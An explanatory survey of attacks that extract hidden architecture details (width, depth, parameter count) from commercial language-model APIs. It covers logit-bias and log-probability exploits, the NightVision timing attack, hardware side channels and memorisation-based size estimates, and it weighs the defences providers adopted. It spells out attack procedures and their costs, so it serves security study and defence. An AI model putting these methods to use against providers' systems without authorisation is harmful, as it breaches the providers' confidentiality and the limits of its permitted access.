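Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 of its outputs for less than $1,000. The singular values of these outputs dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, which suggested a width in that range. They considered such a width somewhat abnormal and suspected that errors had inflated the count, since each corrupted output adds a direction. About 504 corrupted outputs would make a model of width 4,096 look like one of width 4,600. Because developers traditionally choose powers of two, the researchers settled on 4,096 (2¹²).

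The measurement is much stronger evidence for an upper limit of about 4,650 than for a width of 4,096. The convention of using powers of two is only weak evidence for 4,096, because several models don't follow it. Babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, GPT-2 XL has 1,600, and two of the LLaMA models have 5,120 and 6,656. Carlini's team knew the true widths of two closely related models but could not say whether they matched.

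Most known transformers with a width of 4,096 have about seven billion parameters, so Finlayson and colleagues thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many for each token. If it was a mixture-of-experts model, the total could be much higher. This guess depends on the uncertain width estimate and on the assumption that OpenAI gave the model typical proportions.

### Defences and what they cost customers

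The simplest defences limit what customers can do with logit bias. Others change the model's outputs or the model itself.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Prevents it | Customers lose a tool for constraining the model's text or imitating fine-tuning |
| Offer only a list of banned tokens | Prevents it | Customers can block words but cannot make them slightly more or less likely |
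| Forbid logit bias together with log-probabilities | Makes it about ten times as expensive | Customers lose only the combination |
| Cap the number of biased queries per prompt | Hides the width if the cap is low enough | The provider must track every customer's queries |
| Add noise to the logits | Depends on the type of noise | Answers and probabilities become less accurate |
| Simulate a larger width | Misleads the attacker | Small random changes to the outputs |
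| Redesign the final layers | Prevents it | A new, and possibly slower, model |

Capping queries is difficult. The cap cannot depend on the model's width, or anyone who discovered the cap would learn the width. An attacker can also open many accounts, so the provider would have to pool the query records of all its customers, which creates a privacy risk. Carlini and colleagues also considered software that detects suspicious patterns of queries, but existing detectors are often easy to defeat.

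Finlayson and colleagues point out a weakness in defences that only make the attack more expensive. Once someone has collected d complete outputs, every later output is a mixture of them, so an attacker can calculate all of it from about d of its entries. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this reduces the number of calls needed for a complete output from at least 20,000 to about 800. One person could pay to collect the first d outputs and publish them for everyone else to use.

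Researchers have since studied noise more than any other defense. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) shows that several obvious versions fail. If the provider adds fresh noise to each reply, the attacker can repeat each prompt about 40 times and average the noise away. Adding the same noise to every output barely changes the rank. Multiplying the logits by random factors between 1 and 11 badly damaged the model's answers but still left the width visible.

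Boyle and colleagues propose adding noise that depends on the prompt and a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so an attacker can't remove it by repeating the prompt and averaging the results, while different prompts get noise that looks unrelated. In the most successful version, the provider first applies a function that spreads the high logits apart and squeezes the low ones together, so the noise seldom changes which tokens rank highest. They tested these defences on Mistral-7B, an open model with a width of 4,096. They measured quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and with perplexity, which is lower when a larger model finds the text more predictable.

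| Version of Mistral-7B | MMLU score | Perplexity | Hid the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 57.8% | 3.40 | No |
| Random noise on a quarter of tokens | 55.3% | 3.58 | Yes |
| Fixed increase of 2 on half the tokens | 49.3% | 4.49 | Yes |
| Fixed increase of 3 on a tenth of tokens | 44.8% | 6.43 | Yes |
| Spread logits, then random noise on a quarter | 56.6% | 3.37 | Yes |

The last version reduces the quality of the text only slightly, but it greatly distorts the probabilities. On average, it moves about half of the total probability from some tokens to others. Log-probabilities would therefore be much less useful to customers who read them as a measure of the model's confidence, and those customers are the reason a provider would keep the feature.

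Noise may also protect the matrix better than the width. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, added increasingly strong noise to a toy model of width 64. Even when the noise was as large as the logits, the attack measured the width correctly, while the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise. But Boyle and colleagues hid Mistral's width with noise of similar strength. The results probably differ because a real model has many weak directions, which noise hides more easily than the similarly strong directions of a toy model.

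To simulate a larger width, the provider adds columns to W and fills the matching entries of the hidden vector with random numbers. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, look as if it had 1,024. They kept the added columns small enough to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged but large enough to look real. If the random numbers changed with every query, however, an attacker could probably average them away.

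The width can be measured because the model's outputs fit into a small space, and a provider can redesign the model to prevent this. One way is to split the last layer in two, with a non-linear step between the two layers and a middle width greater than the vocabulary size. The second layer would then have more entries than the square of the vocabulary size, or over ten billion for 100,000 tokens. Finlayson and colleagues prefer existing designs that avoid the softmax bottleneck, for example by working with single bytes instead of a large vocabulary, but the provider would have to train a new model.

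### What OpenAI and Google changed

Google restricted the combination of logit bias and log-probabilities, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to this attack. Carlini and colleagues take this as evidence that a small decision about an API can make an attack possible or prevent it completely.

OpenAI kept both features but separated them. A customer explained in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the log-probabilities that the API returned. The customer had been using a large bias to see the log-probabilities of a few chosen tokens, and asked for a workaround. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company added log-probabilities to its main chat API on 15 December 2023, the same month that Carlini's team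 sent out their warnings. The *Changelog* has no entry for the change in March.

The separation made the attack harder but not impossible. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how a customer of OpenAI's API could still find the log-probability of any token. The customer searches for the smallest bias that makes the model choose that token over the most likely one, then subtracts the bias from the most likely token's log-probability, which the API returns. Each extra query doubles the precision of the bias, but the customer has to repeat the search for each token.

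An OpenAI help page still describes a logit bias of −100 to 100 for some models, which can be used, for example, to discourage a particular word. Log-probabilities have become harder to get. Another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do not support them. However, a developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* did receive log-probabilities from both models after switching the reasoning off. According to Boyle and colleagues, the particular queries that Carlini's team used no longer work on major models.

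### Whether the attack can go deeper

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the output matrix. They valued the result as the first precise information anyone had extracted from a deployed transformer, and left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation already does. Finlayson and colleagues likewise argued that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model.

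Copying the whole model would also require the other layers, and Carlini and colleagues know of no way to extract them. Asked whether the attack could extend to the entire model, they answered "Probably not", at least not directly. The rank argument works because logits are weighted sums of fixed columns. The layers below contain non-linear steps, and the argument fails if there is even one.

In June 2026, Khilar reported no progress past the last layer and argued that the outputs do not contain much of the missing information. In one toy model, the inputs to a layer varied in only 8 of 64 dimensions. The layer's first matrix had 2,048 weights, and Khilar could alter it in 1,792 independent ways without changing any output. Adding two neurons that cancelled each other out also changed nothing, so an outsider could not determine the number of neurons from the outputs.

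These proportions depend on the toy model's narrow range of inputs, and Khilar leaves open whether they hold for realistic models. The argument also matters less to an attacker who only wants a working copy, because any matrix that produces the same outputs will do. The harder problem is finding even one such matrix, and the non-linear steps remain the main obstacle to that.

Theorists have begun to study a model's inner components. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyses how someone with only black-box access could recover a transformer's attention weights. The paper treats a simplified setting and claims no immediate implications for deployed models.

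## Estimating width, depth and size through a restricted API

The 2024 attacks relied on logit bias. NightVision, a July 2026 attack by Ellis and colleagues, targets APIs that don't offer logit bias and return only the log-probability of each sampled token. It estimates the model's width from these log-probabilities, then combines that estimate with response times to estimate the depth and parameter count.

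### Common-set prompting

The first stage uses the same low-rank argument as the 2024 attacks. The attacker needs a table of log-probabilities with a row for each prompt and a column for each token. The table must have more than d rows and more than d columns, with no empty cells. A customer could fill any cell on demand with logit bias, but without it a cell stays empty until the model samples that token in reply to that prompt. Ordinary prompts are useless for this. For example, a good model will almost never sample anything but "Paris" after "The capital of France is".

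NightVision therefore begins by searching for prompts that spread the next-token probabilities widely. Each candidate is a string of five random characters from sets such as Arabic, Braille, emoji and mathematical symbols. The search finds the string whose most likely next token has the lowest probability, then changes one character at a time and keeps any change that lowers that probability further. Finally, it selects the 20,000 prompts with the flattest probabilities.

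The attacker also sets the temperature to 2, the maximum on most current APIs, but still needs a good prompt. For one prompt from Ellis and colleagues, the 100 most likely tokens accounted for 68% of the probability at a temperature of 1 and 14% at 2. For a more predictable prompt, the figures were 95% and 34%.

The attacker then sends every prompt up to a million times, asks for a single token each time, and records the token with its log-probability. Some cells are still empty afterwards. In this small example, "seen" means that the model drew the token at least once:

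| Prompt | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D | Token E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | seen | seen | seen | – | seen |
| 2 | seen | seen | seen | – | seen |
| 3 | seen | – | seen | seen | – |
| 4 | seen | seen | seen | – | seen |

Only tokens A and C appear in every row. To keep more than those two, the program repeatedly deletes the row or column with the largest share of empty cells. It deletes token D first, because three of its four cells are empty, and then prompt 3, because it lacks two of the four remaining tokens. That leaves a full table of three prompts and four tokens. These four tokens are the common set, which must contain more than d tokens for an attacker to infer the width from the rank.

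Probability theory gives an idea of the number of draws. If the model chose evenly among V tokens, then after N draws for each of D prompts, the expected number of tokens seen under every prompt would be

V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)ᴺ)ᴰ

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20,000 prompts, finding a common set of 4,096 tokens takes about 870,000 draws per prompt, or 17 billion in total. The number of draws per prompt grows only with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so doubling the prompts would add about 70,000 draws to each. Real models do not give every token the same probability, so rare tokens take longer to appear, but the deletion step partly compensates because a token no longer has to appear under all 20,000 prompts.

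### Finding the width in a blurred spectrum

In the 2024 attacks, the singular values of the output matrix fell by several orders of magnitude right after position d. In NightVision's matrix, they shrink gradually, with no clear boundary between the part that comes from the model and the part that comes from rounding.

Ellis and colleagues therefore look for a bend in the curve. They take the arctangent of each eigenvalue, which here is the square of a singular value. This pushes the large values close together and leaves the small ones nearly unchanged. For example, 1,000,000 becomes 1.571, 1,000 becomes 1.570, 1 becomes 0.785, and 0.01 stays at 0.01. The transformed curve has a plateau followed by a slope. The program finds two points on the slope that should lie on either side of d, picks the sharpest bend between them, and rounds up to a multiple of 128, since developers nearly always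 choose such widths.

This method worked on one of two models with a true width of 4,096 and failed on the other. For OLMo-3-7B, the landmarks were at 3,585 and 4,730, and the sharpest bend was within a few positions of the true width. For Llama-3.1-8B, the landmarks were at 1,655 and 3,077, so every possible estimate was too low, probably because even a million draws per prompt had not revealed all of the model's directions. An attacker who didn't know the true width would have to keep buying draws to see whether the estimate was still rising.

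### Depth from response times

Before a model can produce its first token, it has to process the whole prompt, a step called prefill. In each layer, the attention mechanism compares every token of the prompt with the others, which takes work proportional to ℓ²d for a prompt of ℓ tokens. The rest of the layer takes work proportional to ℓd². Doubling the length of a prompt therefore quadruples the first kind of work and only doubles the second, so attention dominates when the prompt is long enough. Ellis and colleagues model the time to the first token as

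T ≈ β·L·ℓ²·d + α

Here β reflects the speed of the hardware and software, and α is a fixed overhead. The attacker times open models whose depth and width are public and fits β and α to the results. The attacker then times the target, inserts the width from the first stage and solves for L. Suppose a known model with 32 layers takes two seconds longer on a prompt of 32,000 tokens than on one of 16,000. If the difference is three seconds for an unknown model of the same width on the same hardware, the formula gives 48 layers.

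"Long enough" means thousands of tokens. The researchers estimate that attention starts to dominate at about 16,000 tokens for a model with the proportions of Llama-3.1-8B. They sent 100 requests at each length, asked for one token of output, and averaged the times after discarding extreme values. This stage needs only about 10 million tokens, since extra measurements barely improved the estimates.

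The formula fits poorly when a model's layers perform a different kind of computation. In the Qwen3.5 family, some layers use a form of attention whose computation does not grow with the square of the prompt length, so the models followed a line with a different slope. Two of IBM's Granite 3.0 models accept only 4,096 tokens, too few for attention to dominate the computation, and the estimates for them had large errors.

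Timing alone determines only the product of depth and width. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 fits the same measurements as one with 16 layers and a width of 8,192. With typical proportions, the second has twice as many parameters in its layers. An error in the width therefore carries over to the other estimates. If the first stage gives 3,072 instead of 4,096, the depth comes out as 43 instead of 32 and the parameter count is about a quarter too low.

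### From width and depth to a parameter count

For the final step, Ellis and colleagues assume that the target resembles Meta's Llama models:

P = 2Vd + L(2 + 2r + 3f)d² + (2L + 1)d

The first term covers the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and the output matrix, each with V rows and d columns. The second covers the layers. Each layer has two full-size attention matrices, two smaller ones that are r times that size, and three feed-forward matrices that are f times the full size. The last term covers the normalisation steps and is negligible.

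By default, the researchers use the proportions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, r = 1/4 and f = 3.5, so the bracket equals 2 + 0.5 + 10.5 = 13. For a width of 4,096, a depth of 32 and a vocabulary of 128,256, the calculation is:

| Part of the model | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two embedding matrices | 2 × 128,256 × 4,096 | 1.05 billion |
| Layers | 32 × 13 × 4,096² | 6.98 billion |
| Normalisation | 65 × 4,096 | 0.0003 billion |
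| Total | | 8.03 billion |

Llama-3.1-8B has exactly this design, and its true size is 8.03 billion parameters. Other models fit the design less well. Qwen3-8B has smaller feed-forward matrices, so the default proportions give an estimate of 9.1 billion parameters instead of the true 8.2 billion, even with the correct width, depth and vocabulary.

The default formula estimates total size much less accurately for mixture-of-experts models because it has no term for the number of experts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has a width of 2,048 and 48 layers, it gives 3.2 billion parameters. That is close to the 3.4 billion that the model uses for each token but far below its total of 30.5 billion. In their tests, Ellis and colleagues looked up a model's real proportions when they had them on file, but an attacker could not do this for a model whose design is secret.

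### Accuracy on 32 open models

They tuned the method on seven open models and tested it on 32 others, with 135 million to 30 billion parameters.

| Estimate | Models | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Width | All 32 | 23% |
| Width | Mixture-of-experts models only | 9% |
| Depth and parameter count, with an accurate width | At least 3 billion parameters | About 53% |
| Width, in the full attack | Larger models | About 40% |
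| Depth, in the full attack | Larger models | About 25% |
| Parameter count, in the full attack | Larger models | About 65% |

The width estimate was exact for four of the 32 models and within 10% for twelve. The worst errors, between 49% and 64%, were on dense models (those without experts) from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families. For models below three billion parameters, the depth and size estimates were often off by more than 100%. They were much more accurate than average for some larger models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, where the depth was off by about 16% and the size by 14%.

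The average depth error is oddly lower in the full attack, where each stage uses the previous stage's estimate, than in the test with an accurate width. The two averages probably cover different selections of models, so the difference doesn't show that a poor width estimate helps.

Eleven of the 32 models have a width of 2,048, so guessing 2,048 every time, without sending a single query, would be exactly right for those eleven and have a mean error of about 41% across all 32. NightVision roughly halves that error but gets fewer widths exactly right. It extracts some information about width, though much less than the 2024 attacks, which recovered the exact width of all five OpenAI models.

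With a 65% error in the parameter count, a model with 100 billion parameters would be estimated at 35 billion or 165 billion. A competitor might be able to tell from such an estimate whether a model is small or large, but other methods can estimate size from text alone. None of the test models was wider than 4,096 or had more than 30 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy on much larger commercial models.

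### What the attack would cost

NightVision needs between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens per target, with a median of about 4 × 10¹¹. Each call uses about 40 tokens, only one of which is output, so the median attack takes around ten billion calls.

In September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest flagship model. At those prices, the median attack would cost about $44,000, with $39,000 for input and $5,000 for output. On GPT-6 Sol, which charged $2 and $10 per million, it would cost about $880,000. Roughly three-quarters of the tokens in the estimate come from system prompts, the instructions that precede a user's message, so the attack would cost less on a service that didn't charge for them. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues paid between $200 and $800 to recover the exact width of each gpt-3.5-turbo model.

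Ellis and colleagues estimate that NightVision needs 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack, but their comparison favours NightVision. They count the tokens NightVision needs to get within 30% of the true width, which it managed for 23 model configurations, while the older attack gives the exact width. They also assume that the older attack collects a score for every token in the vocabulary, although scores for slightly more than d tokens are enough. They report a ratio of 33 for OLMo-2-7B, but it would be about 800 if the older attack collected only the scores it needs.

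Rate limits are another obstacle. In December 2026, OpenAI's *Compare models* listed limits of 1, 4 and 40 million tokens per minute for different classes of customer. At the highest limit, 4 × 10¹¹ tokens would take a week and require nearly 17,000 requests a second, each a short string of unrelated symbols. At the lowest limit, they would take nine months. An attacker could spread the work over many accounts, but a provider that looked for this pattern should find it easily.

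### Which APIs still return log-probabilities

Ellis and colleagues conclude that today's APIs still reveal too much to keep a model's design fully hidden. That conclusion depends on whether the APIs still return the number that NightVision needs, and the APIs for many of the best-known models do not.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells customers to remove log-probabilities and temperature from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so the first stage of NightVision cannot run on them.

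Models that do accept it may give attackers close to the access NightVision assumes. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers who tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 received the log-probability of the sampled token, but requests for two or more alternatives often produced server errors. One participant suspected that OpenAI accepted a temperature setting for these models but silently ignored it, which would make the attack harder.

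A participant in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, wrote that OpenAI masks the log-probability of any sampled token outside the 20 most likely. If that is true, common-set prompting cannot work on those models, because it needs thousands of tokens in every row and each prompt would yield only 20. The participant gave no evidence, but any customer could check the claim with a few calls at a high temperature.

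Google's guide *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains how to request log-probabilities for up to 20 alternatives for each token, but the feature later stopped working on newer models. One developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had succeeded until that day. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a fault or a decision. The reply was that the system was working as intended and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models". The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

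The broadest count of model endpoints that return log-probabilities is a year old. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a request to every model endpoint on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities.

| Models | Log-probabilities | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
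| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | November 2026 |
| Gemini 3.x | No | Undated forum reply |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Undated forum post |
| All xAI models on OpenRouter | Yes, eight per token | 2025 |
| Some hosted Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models | Yes, usually 5 or 20 per token | 2025 |

Chauvin and colleagues include no Anthropic models in their examples of models that provide log-probabilities. Many of the models they list have public weights, so nobody needs an attack to learn their design. The closed models still vulnerable to NightVision's first stage are therefore mainly OpenAI's smaller ones and, if nothing has changed since 2025, xAI's. Getting 20 log-probabilities per reply instead of one would not help the attacker much, because the 20 most likely tokens for a given prompt are the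 same every time.

Some APIs may have been less restricted than Ellis and colleagues assume. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, wrote that logit bias still let customers of two OpenAI APIs find the log-probability of any token. Where that remains possible, an attacker has no reason to use NightVision.

Removing log-probabilities entirely blocks the first stage, but customers lose a way to check the service. Chauvin and colleagues use log-probabilities to detect when a provider has quietly changed a model, at a cost of about 14 cents a year for hourly checks.

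### From a laboratory server to a commercial service

Ellis and colleagues ran every model themselves on a single graphics processor and measured response times one request at a time. A commercial service processes many customers' requests in batches and spreads them over many machines. Both practices slightly change the arithmetic. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the one-letter prompt "x" for two weeks, the log-probabilities fluctuated between replies.

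Such noise would blur a spectrum that is already hard to read. NightVision's program looks for the bend at fixed heights on the curve, so stronger noise could hide the bend or force the attacker to retune the program without a known answer to check it against. The attacker can average out the noise for tokens that the model draws many times, but not for those it draws only once. In 2024, attackers could tell which copy of the model had answered by comparing two tokens within the same reply, which they can't do when each reply gives only one token.

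Caching can distort timing measurements in a way that averaging does not correct. OpenAI's price list offers a 90% discount on cached input, where its servers have already processed the same opening text and can skip that work. Ellis and colleagues built their long prompts by repeating a fixed passage, so a cache would make most of their measurements meaningless. An attacker could avoid this by starting each prompt with different text.

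The unknown hardware is harder to correct for. The researchers tested a correction by fitting the formula on one type of Nvidia processor and applying it to another, and the errors stayed at about 50%. The correction compares the reference models with a group of models on the target's hardware and attributes the average difference in speed to the hardware. If the target were the only model in that group, the calculation would return the average depth of the reference models, regardless of the measurements. An attacker therefore needs other models on the same hardware and has to assume that their depths resemble those of the reference models.

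Reasoning also complicates the attack. Ellis and colleagues switched it off wherever a model allowed, to keep their measurements consistent. A model that always reasons first may produce thousands of hidden tokens before the first visible one, and the delay then depends on how long it reasons as well as on the length of the prompt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run without reasoning, so neither stage of the attack would work on them as published.

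Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the timing estimates in varied serving environments. Their experiments show that a single log-probability per token carries usable information about width, but not that anyone can measure a commercial model this way. A test on a live service whose provider agreed to confirm the answer, as OpenAI did in 2024, would be much stronger evidence.

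### Attackers who share the hardware

An attacker with a program on the same machine as a network can observe its work in much finer detail than an API customer, who sees only one delay for the whole network. In *Leaky DNN* (2020), Wei and colleagues studied an attacker who shares a graphics processor with a developer while the developer trains a network. The processor switches between the two programs, and the attacker could infer the network's layer types and their settings from the resulting delays in their own program. DeepSniffer, which Hu and colleagues published the same year, learned to reconstruct a network's sequence of layers from traces of its running time and memory traffic.

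These attacks targeted much smaller networks than today's language models. They are still a stronger threat than NightVision to anyone whose hardware an attacker can reach, because the attacker can observe individual operations and does not have to infer the depth from a total. The risk is greatest for an organisation that runs a secret model on processors it shares with other cloud tenants. To protect the model, it would have to keep other tenants' programs off those processors, since restricting the API would not stop an attacker who never uses it.

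## Estimating parameter counts from what a model remembers

NightVision needs log-probabilities, and its parameter estimates were off by about 65% on average. In 2026, two researchers estimated model size from output text alone by testing how much a model had memorised. Nikolić, in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, asked models to continue famous texts. Bojie Li, chief scientist at Pine AI, asked them obscure factual questions. Both calibrated their tests on open models of known size.

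### Why memory depends on size

The argument rests on three premises. The first is that a model has to store facts. It can work out 17 × 23 from general rules, but no rule gives the founding year of Eliot, Maine.

The second premise is that each parameter can store only a limited amount of information. A fact that picks out one answer from a million equally likely ones carries about 20 bits, so a billion such facts carry 20 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need at least 10 billion parameters to hold them. The true limit is uncertain, and *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) cites estimates from 1.4 to 3.6 bits per parameter, depending on the type of model and the method of measurement.

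Li found good evidence that developers have not learned to fit more facts into a model of a given size. Among 96 open models released between September 2023 and April 2026, newer models did no better on the obscure questions than older ones of the same size. By contrast, scores at a given size on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about two percentage points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis of the obscure questions in several ways and got the same result each time.

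The third premise is that developers train their models on roughly the same material. If they did not, a low score might only mean that a model had never seen the answers.

Even if all three premises hold, they don't give a parameter count, because nobody can count every fact in a model. Both researchers therefore test a sample of facts and use the open models to convert scores into parameter counts.

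### Continuing famous texts

Nikolić chose 37 texts that almost any large collection of training data should contain, including *Hamlet*, the Bible, *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution. Nikolić took 100 random fragments from each text at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words, and asked the model for the next word. For the fragment "be or not to be that is the", the right answer is "question". Each request was phrased in five ways, and the model passed if any of its five replies was correct.

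This gives 222 accuracy figures per model, one for each text and length. Nikolić adds another 222 by subtracting from each figure the model's accuracy on four recent, little-known texts, to separate memory from general skill at guessing the next word. These 444 numbers are the model's accuracy profile.

A full test takes 123,000 short requests, which total a few million input tokens and usually less than a million output tokens. This would cost about a dollar on GPT-6 Luna at September 2026 prices, compared with $44,000 for the median NightVision attack.

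Nikolić then reduces each profile to a single index, z, using principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the weighted sum of the 444 numbers that varies most from model to model. The calculation does not use the models' sizes, so z tracks size only if size is the main reason the profiles differ. If the models had differed more in training time, z might have measured that instead.

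The last step fits an exponential curve to the open models:

P ≈ 41.18 × e^(0.62z) billion parameters

An index of 0 corresponds to 41 billion parameters, an index of 1 to 77 billion and an index of 2 to 142 billion. For 19 dense models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, the curve explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of size (R² = 0.95). Nikolić also left out each model in turn, repeated the whole calculation with the other 18, and predicted the size of the omitted model. All 19 predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size.

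That test is less demanding for the largest models. The only two with 405 billion parameters are Hermes models retrained from the same Llama 3.1 network, and the next largest has 124 billion. When Nikolić left out one Hermes model, the other was still in the calibration set.

### Testing which of two models is larger

Nikolić's second method compares two models directly. For each text, it averages the difference in their accuracy over the six lengths, then checks whether one model's lead across the texts could be due to chance.

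Suppose there were only four texts, and model A led by 3, 2 and 4 percentage points on three of them and trailed by 1 on the fourth. The total lead is 8 points. If neither model were better, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Of the 16 possible combinations of signs, two give a total of 8 or more, so the chance of such a lead is 12.5%. That is above the 5% threshold Nikolić uses, so these four texts would not be enough to conclude that model A is better. The test should use one score per text because a model that was trained on unusually many copies of *Hamlet* will do well on it at every length, so its results at the six lengths are not independent evidence.

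Nikolić ran the test on all 342 ordered pairs of the 19 dense models. When the test identified one model as larger, it was right about 91% of the time, and it detected 87% of the cases where one really was larger.

### Lower bounds for mixture-of-experts and closed models

Nikolić expects a mixture-of-experts model, with only some of its parameters active at a time, to recall less than a dense model of the same total size. For these models, the method gives only a lower bound. This is either half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the target significantly beat, whichever is higher. Nikolić tested 16 open mixture-of-experts models, including these:

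| Model | Listed size (billions) | Lower bound (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 405 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1,000 | 111 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 670 | 405 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 111 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 176 | 151 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 | 35 |

None of the 16 bounds exceeds the size Nikolić lists for the model, but they range from 11% to 86% of that size. The tightest, 151 billion parameters for WizardLM-2 8x22B, is probably too high. Nikolić lists that model at 176 billion, which is 8 × 22 billion, but it is a retrained version of Mixtral 8x22B, which has only 141 billion because its eight experts share some layers.

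Nikolić also tested 21 closed models. The highest bound was 433 billion parameters, for Claude Opus 4.6. The bounds were 405 billion each for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 217 billion for GPT-5.3, and 111 billion each for GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Nikolić suggests that Google and Anthropic have kept enlarging their models, while OpenAI's have stayed roughly the same size.

The bounds are too loose to support that conclusion. MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, got the same bound as GPT-4o. Most of the bounds come from the pairwise test, which can only return the size of a model in the comparison set. A bound of 111 billion means the target beat Cohere's Command A but no larger model. Since the set has no models between 124 and 405 billion parameters, a modest improvement in recall can more than triple the bound.

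### Asking obscure questions

Li's test, Incompressible Knowledge Probes, has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Li sorted them by putting each one to six reference models of increasing size. A question is in the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third doesn't. None of the six could answer the questions in the seventh tier.

| Tier | Size at which models should start to answer | Example |
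|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1–0.5 billion | The capital of Norway |
| 2 | 0.5–7 billion | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | 7–32 billion | The year Hunan Normal University opened |
| 4 | 32–235 billion | The research field of Peter Druschel, a computer scientist |
| 5 | 235 billion–1 trillion | The founding year of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | 1–10 trillion | The research field of Jeffrey Helt, a computer scientist |
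| 7 | Over 10 trillion | The country where Tadekho Hill lies |

In the latest version, a model's score A is its share of correct answers, averaged over the seven tiers. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(P), with P in billions

GPT-5.5 scored 0.826, which gives a logarithm of 3.67 and an estimated size of about 4.7 trillion parameters. One extra percentage point in the score raises the estimate by 16%, and ten extra points raise it more than fourfold.

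The line accounts for 91% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.910). When Li left out one model at a time, half the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size and 86% were within a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction, so GPT-5.5 could have from 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the range is 1.1 to 11 trillion. Much of each range lies beyond the largest calibration model, so these estimates also assume the line stays straight at larger sizes.

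Some errors on open models were much larger than the interval suggests. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and the smaller V4 Flash has 284 billion. With reasoning switched off, the line gives 181 billion for Pro and 1.5 trillion for Flash, which puts them in the wrong order. Li also left a few open models out of the calibration because they refused too many questions or later training had damaged their recall. These exclusions make the fit look better than it would for an arbitrary closed model, since nobody can tell in advance whether that model should be left out too.

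Scores on the hardest tier are a poor guide to model size. SmolLM2-360M, which has 0.36 billion parameters, answered 18% of the questions in that tier correctly, compared with 20% for GPT-5.5. Lucky guesses may partly explain the similar scores, since the latest scoring does not penalise wrong answers.

### How the estimates changed after outsiders checked them

Li's first version, from April 2026, attracted attention on social media for estimating that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC reproduced the calculation and found two serious problems.

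One was an undisclosed scoring step that raised negative tier scores to zero, although Li's paper stated that they stayed negative. That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a small model that got 5 of a tier's 200 questions right, got 150 wrong and declined the rest would score −0.725 on that tier before that step. Raising such scores to zero helped small models most, because they guess more often. This flattened the fitted line, so a high score corresponded to a much larger model.

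Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, mostly hard ones. Some were about researchers who share a name with other researchers. After they removed these questions and the hidden step, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They saw the drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices, and did not present the new estimate as the true size.

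Li accepted the criticism and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". Li's reply included a table of estimates under different scoring rules and calibration sets. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters.

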